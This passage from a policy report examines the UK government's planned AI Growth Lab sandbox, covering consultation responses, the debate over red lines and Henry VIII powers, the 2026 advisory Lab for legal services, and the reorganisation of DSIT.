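BCS's experts saw few regulatory barriers as such and mainly wanted clarity, above all about how data protection law applies to training and testing AI models. Responsible AI UK noted that organisations sometimes follow rules that do not exist. For example, many protect truly anonymised data as if it were personal data, although UK data protection law does not cover it.

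The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, had similar complaints. In *The legal sector needs clarity more than flexibility* (2026), it reports that two thirds of lawyers already use AI. It wanted guidance on whether solicitors must anonymise client data before entering it into an AI tool, whether a lawyer must always supervise the tool, and who is liable for bad advice. According to Legal Futures' *Clients demanding AI chatbots to "circumvent lawyers"*, law firms described their clients' appetite for relaxing the duty of confidentiality as "incredibly low".

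The legal regulator, the SRA, can already relax some of its own rules. Its *Response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* describes a two-year waiver, granted in April 2025, that lets solicitors employed by the company Valla carry out AI-assisted claims management. In May 2025 the SRA also authorised Garfield.Law, which it calls the first AI-driven law firm. Both products reached the market without a new Act, but neither case shows whether other products would need one.

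When respondents did name a law, it often fell within DSIT's proposed red lines. BILETA, an association of academics who study law and technology, complained that copyright law has no exception for commercial text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material. But DSIT had ruled out changes to intellectual property rights. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research body, suggested in its *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (2025) that the consultation required by redundancy law may discourage firms from redesigning jobs early. The Lab could not change that requirement either, because it protects workers.

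*The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's response to the AI Growth Lab* (Webster, 2026) describes the opposite problem, that the police lack a dedicated legal framework for live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. An exemption cannot fill that gap, and Webster acknowledged that trials might conflict with human rights law, another red line. The Lab could still provide supervision, but Parliament would have to supply the missing rules.

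Among the possible priorities, respondents disagreed most about health. Responsible AI UK listed health and care among the UK's strengths, while BCS would include the running of healthcare but exclude safety-critical treatment. The Royal College of Nursing demanded that DSIT remove healthcare altogether and generally opposed the scheme in other sectors too. It argued that existing procedures could deal with any rule that needed changing, and warned that an industrial dispute could follow if employers asked nurses to work outside the regulatory framework. DSIT answered that patient safety would "always be paramount", but did not address the risk to a nurse's registration if a trial went wrong.

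### Lessons from earlier sandboxes

BCS and Webster both said in answer to question 12 that they had never taken part in a sandbox, so their advice on question 13 was not based on first-hand experience. BCS wrote that the main value of a sandbox is access to regulators and quick answers from them, and ranked this above suspending rules. This agrees with the FCA's experience.

The RSS wanted the Lab to state that taking part does not mean official approval, and to decide before any live trial who would pay for failures. The first request could make a licence less attractive to investors, who might otherwise see it as an official endorsement. Responsible AI UK used the term "risk washing" for the danger that a sandbox makes a product look safer than it is. Which? asked for a public report at the end of every pilot, which would at least let customers and competitors see what the trial found.

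### What pilots could and could not change

Responsible AI UK gave DSIT its clearest support on question 14. It said rules that require a person to do a task are good candidates for modification where AI can match or exceed human performance, provided other safeguards replace them. BCS would allow only procedural and reversible changes, such as longer deadlines for reporting to regulators or supervised trials of new ways to explain an AI system's decisions.

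Respondents disagreed most about whether to add data protection to the red lines in question 15. Which? wanted to add it, along with privacy and protection from discrimination. Responsible AI UK would protect data protection principles, including fairness, transparency and people's rights over their data, but might streamline some procedures. Webster saw room for flexibility in data protection. DSIT had not stated whether its red line for fundamental rights covered data protection, so respondents could not tell whether they were asking for a change or for something already planned.

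Responsible AI UK's other additions included the Equality Act, freedom of information, environmental standards and the laws against money laundering and terrorist financing. It also wanted safety standards to stay intact wherever harm could be irreversible, as in robotics, but would consider testing changes to general product safety rules elsewhere. BCS named radiation dose limits, clinical safety limits and aviation standards as rules that must remain in force. These proposals are more precise than DSIT's phrase "safety provisions" and would allow the radiology pilot.

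The Law Society asked the government to preserve client confidentiality and legal professional privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and their clients out of court. The Law Society's *AI and lawtech* adds that only regulated professionals should carry out reserved legal activities, which the law restricts to authorised people. Conveyancing is one of these activities, so the home-buying agent could not do that part of its work alone, whoever ran the Lab.

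Some respondents thought DSIT had protected too much. BCS opposed a blanket red line for intellectual property because the law on AI training data and outputs is unsettled. It still preferred contracts and guidance to suspending statute. IFOW wanted participants to give up intellectual property protections that would stop the Lab from examining their systems. This would help the supervisor rather than the firm, whereas DSIT had asked how to safeguard participants' patents.

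### Oversight, entry and supervision

Question 16 listed three forms of oversight: parliamentary scrutiny of modifications, a statutory committee of regulators and independent experts, and public reporting. Which? chose all three. BCS and Responsible AI UK chose the committee and public reporting, and BCS would involve Parliament only when the government proposed a permanent change. Webster thought scrutiny of each modification might burden Parliament and that periodic reports could be enough. The Royal College of Nursing wanted unions and patients to take part in oversight, and would let the Lab recommend changes to rules but not make them without clear democratic accountability.

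In DSIT's government-run model, a committee of regulators would help to design pilots. The committee in question 16 may be a different one. If DSIT meant the same committee, its members would be checking pilots they had helped to design. Independent experts would help only if they had no part in the design.

In question 18, DSIT listed several possible entry criteria, including a legal barrier and the prospect that the Lab would help a firm avoid significant compliance costs. The second could admit a product that is already legal but expensive to make compliant. BCS and Responsible AI UK selected both criteria. The RSS proposed adding a concrete plan for measuring whether the pilot had worked. Without such a plan, ministers would have little basis for deciding whether to make a change permanent.

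In answer to question 21, the RSS suggested keeping all testing inside a secure computing environment run by the Lab. This would confine a faulty model, but it fits poorly with DSIT's plan to supervise products in live markets. BCS wanted to limit the number of projects per firm to stop large companies monopolising the Lab's staff. The Royal College of Nursing said AI must never operate autonomously in healthcare, which would rule out DSIT's radiology example.

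### Government, a regulator or neither

| Respondent | Preferred operator | Faster permanent powers |
|---|---|---|
| BCS | Central government | No |
| The Law Society | Lead regulator (the SRA) | Wants parliamentary oversight of any change |
| SRA | No choice between the two | No stated position |
| Webster | Body independent of government | Don't know |
| IFOW | Independent body | No stated position |
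| Responsible AI UK | No single choice; some members want an independent body | Wary, especially for Acts |
| Which? | Either, on conditions | No |
| Royal College of Nursing | Neither | Wants existing procedures |
| RSS | No answer | No |
| ACT | No answer | Maybe |
| BILETA | No stated position | In favour |

BCS preferred central government because it can bring regulators together and absorb the Lab's costs into existing budgets. It also thought the government could negotiate access to the computing power of large cloud companies, which small firms cannot afford alone. Regulators would lend expert staff. Responsible AI UK agreed that the government could coordinate, but warned that it may not know enough about particular sectors and their rules.

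The Law Society chose the SRA because it worried that a sandbox would widen the gap between the government's ambitions and solicitors' professional duties. The SRA was more cautious. It wrote that the government would carry the risks of changing legislation in a government-led Lab, while a regulator-led Lab might work better where the obstacle lay in the regulatory framework or concerned one profession. This distinction is the most useful in the published answers because it ties the choice of operator to the kind of rule at issue.

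DSIT called its two models illustrative but did not offer an independent operator as an option in question 19. Webster and IFOW both proposed one. Webster argued that regulators need independence from government to be effective, and that no single regulator should capture the Lab. IFOW was concerned that firms might hide problems from a Lab run by their own regulator. A firm in a pilot may reveal that it is breaking some other rule, and DSIT had said that regulators would enforce unmodified rules as usual.

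Some members of Responsible AI UK also favoured an independent body, to prevent political manipulation. The network cited the European Blockchain Sandbox, which the law firm Bird & Bird manages for the European Commission. Specialists appointed by the firm recommend projects, the Commission approves them, and the firm finds the right regulators for each one. An outside operator could do the same matching for the Lab, but someone with public authority would still have to grant exemptions and enforce their terms. BCS opposed an independent institute because its costs might be opaque and its skills might lag behind the regulators', though some BCS experts saw bodies such as the National Physical Laboratory as a possible fallback.

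### Making changes permanent

DSIT worded question 22 in favour of faster powers. It asked whether a successful pilot would justify "streamlined powers" and said existing legislative processes took "considerably longer", but did not mention what Parliament would lose. In question 23, it asked only people who had answered "yes" or "maybe" to explain their answers. BCS and Which? answered "no" and gave no reasons under either question.

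The RSS answered "no", arguing that participants have a vested interest in relaxing the rules, which could bias the results of a pilot, so any permanent change should go through the usual consultation and impact assessment. Responsible AI UK cited the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, who argues that experiments in lawmaking can create an illusion of objectivity when their methods are weak. Responsible AI UK would accept a faster route more readily for sectoral regulations than for Acts, and preferably after several experiments.

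ACT made the best case for speed. Like DSIT in its cliff-edge argument, it pointed out that repeated temporary exemptions leave small firms unable to plan and discourage investment, but it still wanted defined parliamentary scrutiny. BILETA also wanted sandbox evidence to lead to streamlined secondary legislation. DSIT's answer to the critics was its promise of "appropriate parliamentary scrutiny", which does not commit the government to the consultation and impact assessment that the RSS requested.

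### Other technologies and further comments

DSIT asked in question 24 whether the Lab should extend beyond AI. It suggested quantum technology, advanced connectivity and clean energy, and gave the example of carbon capture, which faces barriers because regulations class carbon dioxide as a hazardous product. Webster answered "yes". BCS answered "maybe" and named quantum. IFOW would wait for an evaluation of the first phase. Responsible AI UK thought a broader Lab could be useful in emergencies such as pandemics, when governments need to relax rules quickly and a tested procedure would be safer than an improvised one.

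The Royal College of Nursing argued in its further comments that technology companies should supply technical evidence but have no part in any body that can suspend rules from which they profit. DSIT had described the Lab as a collaboration between innovators and government but had not said how it would manage that conflict of interest.

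## 2026: a planned law and an advisory Lab

DSIT's Lab could not start without an Act of Parliament, which ministers promised through much of 2026. In the meantime, they opened a smaller scheme for legal services, the advisory AI Growth Lab. It explains existing law to firms, so it needs no new powers.

### From the Mais Lecture to the King's Speech

The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves (2026), made the first promise on 17 March in *Mais Lecture 2026*, an annual address on the economy. She later described the plan, in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, as a law to let firms test products "in ways current regulation prohibits".

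On 26 March the Conservative peer Lord Holmes asked what legislation the Lab would need. Baroness Lloyd, answering for DSIT, said that the responses to the call for evidence would inform a future bill, and that the Lab would have the power to make "rapid temporary amendments to regulation". Holmes welcomed the Lab but wanted a single AI bill covering every sector instead of a series of separate bills. Lloyd defended the government's policy of regulating most AI at the point of use. In the same exchange, a former health minister said that the NHS had plenty of successful pilots but lacked the money to spread their products to other hospitals, a problem that no change in the law would fix.

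The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, followed on 13 May. It covered 37 bills, according to Osborne Clarke's *Knowledge Notes* (2026), including the Regulating for Growth Bill. Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers* quotes the official briefing, in which the government promised sandboxes for AI products in sectors where existing rules "currently slow innovation". The briefing also mentioned medicines, autonomous ships and defence technology. DSIT had asked in October 2025 whether the Lab should extend beyond AI, and the government now planned a general power to create sandboxes, with AI as one of its uses.

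The second half of the bill would strengthen regulators' existing duty to consider economic growth and give ministers a power to steer regulators on what that duty means in their fields. City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda* names Natural England, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive among the bodies affected. If the duty also covered the regulators that supervise the Lab's pilots, they would judge the safety of new products while under more pressure to support growth. The government says regulators would keep their core responsibilities.

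Reeves repeated DSIT's largest growth figure, £140 billion of extra output, in the June speech, but gave the date as 2035 instead of 2030. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used the 2030 date again in a written answer to Parliament. Narayan repeated DSIT's full range, added a central estimate of £120 billion, and called the estimates "hugely uncertain".

The government does not appear to have published the promised summary of responses. In May, an MP asked whether the department planned to publish a response to the call for evidence. In a reply of 5 June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Narayan said that the insights would inform policy and the choice of priority areas, but did not say whether the department planned to publish a response. Three days later, the government cited the same unpublished evidence as support for starting the advisory Lab with legal services.

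### What the July pamphlet keeps and leaves out

The UK Government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a pamphlet for businesses published on 8 July, is the fullest official account of the planned powers. It sets out the steps of a sandbox from a firm's point of view and describes them as indicative.

The process starts when someone identifies a law that blocks a product. The government then legislates for a sandbox, and businesses can apply only after that. A successful applicant agrees the scope of the test and its safeguards, then tests the product under monitoring while evidence is collected and evaluated. The government decides whether to seek a permanent change to the law and announces the findings. Firms whose products succeeded can then expand.

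A company with a blocked product would therefore have to wait for ministers to legislate before it could apply, and might then lose the place to a competitor. The pamphlet also has no step for a firm whose exemption expires while officials are still weighing the evidence, a problem DSIT had set out to remove.

| Feature | October 2025 proposal | July 2026 pamphlet |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI, with a question about other technologies | Any sector; the AI Growth Lab is one example |
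| Rules open to change | Unclear whether this includes Acts | "Legislation or regulatory rules" |
| Permission for a firm | A licence | Approval to take part, with agreed safeguards |
| Red lines | Consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' rights, intellectual property | None listed |
| Stopping a trial | Supervisors could end it | Testing could be paused or stopped |
| Fines | In the press release only | Not mentioned |
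| Permanent change | A possible power for ministers | Government could "lay legislation" |
| Operator | Government or a lead regulator | Not stated |

The phrase "lay legislation" suggests secondary legislation, because ministers introduce a bill but lay an instrument before Parliament. The pamphlet also includes "legislation" among the rules open to change, a word broad enough to cover Acts, which suggests the Henry VIII power that DSIT had hinted at.

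The pamphlet's most important omission was the red lines, in place of which it made a general commitment to "maintaining standards and protections". Ministers may still intend to put red lines in the bill, since a short guide for businesses need not cover everything. But the pamphlet left unclear whether these would include safety rules, a point on which Lloyd had been vague in March.

The PDF and web versions of the UK Government's pamphlet *Regulatory Sandboxes* differ on who would run the Lab. In the PDF, the new powers would let "regulators" ease or adjust rules, and tests would take place under "regulatory oversight". The web version drops the word "regulators" from the first passage and replaces the second phrase with "state oversight". Both versions say elsewhere that the government would modify the legislation. The web wording leans towards central government, but in both versions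 the AI Growth Lab would "bring multiple regulators together", which is compatible with either of DSIT's models.

The government now plans to offer sandboxes through the Business Growth Service, its existing support service for companies, which might give firms the single entry point that many respondents wanted. It also wrote that the programme would operate across the UK, whereas in October DSIT had offered only to work with the devolved governments on rules that they control.

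### Powers by 2027

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July, and John Healey replaced Reeves as Chancellor. The new government kept the bill. On 7 September, HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) committed Healey to sandbox powers that "will be ready to deploy next year". Healey (2026) was more cautious in the speech itself, *Chancellor John Healey's Growth Speech 2026*, and set only "the aim" of having them in place by then. He mentioned pavement robots, drones and medical treatments as products that firms could test, and did not mention the AI Growth Lab.

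Reeves had said in June that the Business Secretary would bring forward the legislation in the autumn, but the government does not appear to have introduced the Regulating for Growth Bill by early December. On 26 November it announced the introduction of another bill from the same King's Speech, in the Cabinet Office's *'Cutting Costs' Bill to make doing business with Europe cheaper and easier* (2026), but there seems to be no such notice for this one. Without a published text, there are no clauses to check against the pamphlet.

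Healey's date for the powers is still possible, but pilots would come later. Both Houses have to pass the bill, and ministers then have to legislate for a particular sandbox before firms can apply to it. A company would be unwise to plan on having an exemption early in 2027.

### The argument over Henry VIII powers

The most disputed part of the plan is what happens after a successful trial. According to the King's Speech briefing, the bill would let the tested changes "quickly be embedded permanently into law". In *The Regulating For Growth Bill* (2026), Chris Carr, who spent three years developing proposals for a wider bill on regulators, wrote that this sounded like "the mother of all Henry VIII powers" and that he hoped it was. Henry VIII powers let ministers change Acts through secondary legislation.

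Critics of such powers object that Parliament loses its chance to amend. The sandbox power would also have to be broad, because nobody can list in advance every Act that might obstruct a future product. The government that set up a trial would decide whether it had worked.

The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examines bills for excessive powers. Carr says it repeatedly criticised the bill that became the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 for giving ministers overly broad powers. Carr argues that, as a result, the final Act is less flexible and Parliament will have to pass another one sooner. Carr considers this a drawback, but the committee's supporters consider it the purpose of narrow powers, because ministers have to return to Parliament if they want more.

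Carr's main argument is that Parliament is too slow for new technology. Governments have little time for new Acts, and small reforms lose out to bigger priorities. Carr's example is electric scooters, which remain illegal on public roads and pavements years after the Department for Transport proposed a bill to change that. The police must either prosecute riders or ignore the law. Rental scooters are an exception. They have been legal in some English towns since 2020 under trial rules that ministers have extended several times. This strengthens Carr's example, because it shows a pilot remaining temporary for years because the permanent change needs an Act.

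The scooter case is a good reason to let ministers make some permanent changes without a new Act, but a weaker reason to let them do so with little scrutiny. Parliament could require a vote in both Houses and a published evaluation of the trial, and could list Acts that ministers may not change this way. Even with these safeguards, changes would not have to wait for a new bill.

Another possible check is public consultation, which the Royal Statistical Society wanted before any permanent change. This became less certain in September, when HM Treasury announced alongside Healey's speech that ministers had been told public consultations "are not always required". Parliament could therefore be sure of consultation only if the Act required it.

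Carr did not expect much from the bill either. Carr thought it had a reasonably good chance of helping regulation adapt faster, but doubted that ministers would make sandbox changes permanent quickly. Carr also thought the bill would probably make regulation more complicated, which Carr considers the biggest source of regulation's cost.

### The advisory Lab for legal services

The UK government announced the advisory Lab on 8 June in *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. Reeves presented it as a step to take before the legislation.

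Four public bodies take part. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) and the Council for Licensed Conveyancers regulate two of the professions that handle property sales. The Legal Services Board oversees the legal regulators in England and Wales, and the Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data. The Lab is open to legal technology companies, providers of legal services and conveyancing firms. Applications opened on 3 August through an online portal linked from the UK Government's guidance page, *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026).

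A firm that wins a place gets coordinated advice from the four bodies on how existing rules apply to its product. Likely subjects include client confidentiality, data protection, whether the firm can explain an AI system's output, and who is professionally responsible for that output. The Law Society had asked for guidance on similar questions. The regulators will also look for unintended barriers in their own rules.

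Taking part in the Lab does not change any legal requirements, and the government states that it "will not constitute regulatory approval, endorsement or authorisation". A participant therefore can't present its place in the Lab as proof that its product is lawful. The Royal Statistical Society had asked for a statement like the government's.

Coordinated advice could still be very useful, especially to small companies. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) cites survey figures in which the smallest firms spend around eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. But the choice of four bodies limits what the advice can cover. A company developing an AI agent for home buyers could get help with the agent's legal work and its handling of customer data, but not with its mortgage advice, because the Financial Conduct Authority is not a member.

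There appears to be no public list of participants. On 24 November, Legal Futures' *Does the AI Growth Lab mark a turning point for responsible AI* (2026), an article by the software supplier OneAdvanced, still described what the Lab "will give selected organisations" and named none. Legal services seems to be the only sector so far, although the government calls it the first.

### Could it help Genie AI?

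Genie AI is a useful test case for an advisory Lab. In October 2025 its chief executive, Rafie Faruq, hoped to trial an autonomous legal agent in the Lab, but worried that the agent's advice might count as unauthorised legal practice. When he welcomed the advisory Lab in June 2026, Faruq said that Genie was excited to "test our latest innovations" with it. He praised clear, joined-up support from regulators and did not mention the autonomous agent in that statement.

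Whether the advisory Lab can remove Genie's obstacle depends on what the agent does. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain activities for authorised people, including conducting litigation and preparing some property documents, but it does not reserve ordinary legal advice. If the agent only explains an employer's obligations or drafts an employment contract, Faruq's worry may be largely mistaken. The regulators could say so, which would help Genie, though only a court could settle a disputed case.

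Suppose instead that the agent started a court claim for a customer and ran the case by itself. Litigation is a reserved activity, and conducting it without authorisation is a crime. The four bodies could explain this to Genie but could not exempt it. Genie would have to get authorisation, as the AI-driven firm Garfield.Law did, or work through a law firm that already had it. Either way, an authorised business would be responsible for the agent's work, and the agent might be less autonomous than Genie had hoped.

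Some obstacles fall between these two. If one of the SRA's own rules were in the way, the SRA might be able to waive it, as it did for solicitors at Valla. The advisory Lab could identify such a rule, but the SRA would rely on its existing powers to waive it. Genie would need the rule-modifying Lab only if an Act blocked the product and authorisation could not solve the problem. Faruq has not said publicly which of these situations applies to Genie.

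### After DSIT

DSIT, the department that proposed the Lab, is being broken up. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) dates the decision to abolish it to July, after Burnham became Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's statement of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), describes a redistribution of DSIT's functions. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute go to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister. The business department becomes the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and an enlarged culture department takes over telecoms and online safety.

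The statement does not mention the Lab or the regulation of AI, and no minister appears to have said publicly which department is now responsible for the Lab. The business department is still responsible for the bill after the reorganisation. The Lab could reasonably belong there too, but it could also count as AI strategy and go to the Cabinet Office.

Narayan's correspondence doesn't settle the matter. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a committee's letter of 4 September, is addressed to the minister at both departments. Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee from the Cabinet Office on 23 September, but answered October's question about the growth figures on behalf of the business department. A minister who works in both departments may be able to keep the Lab and its legislation together.

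The split also complicates DSIT's government-run model, in which the AI Security Institute would help the Lab. If the business department ran the Lab, it would now have to get that help from the Cabinet Office.
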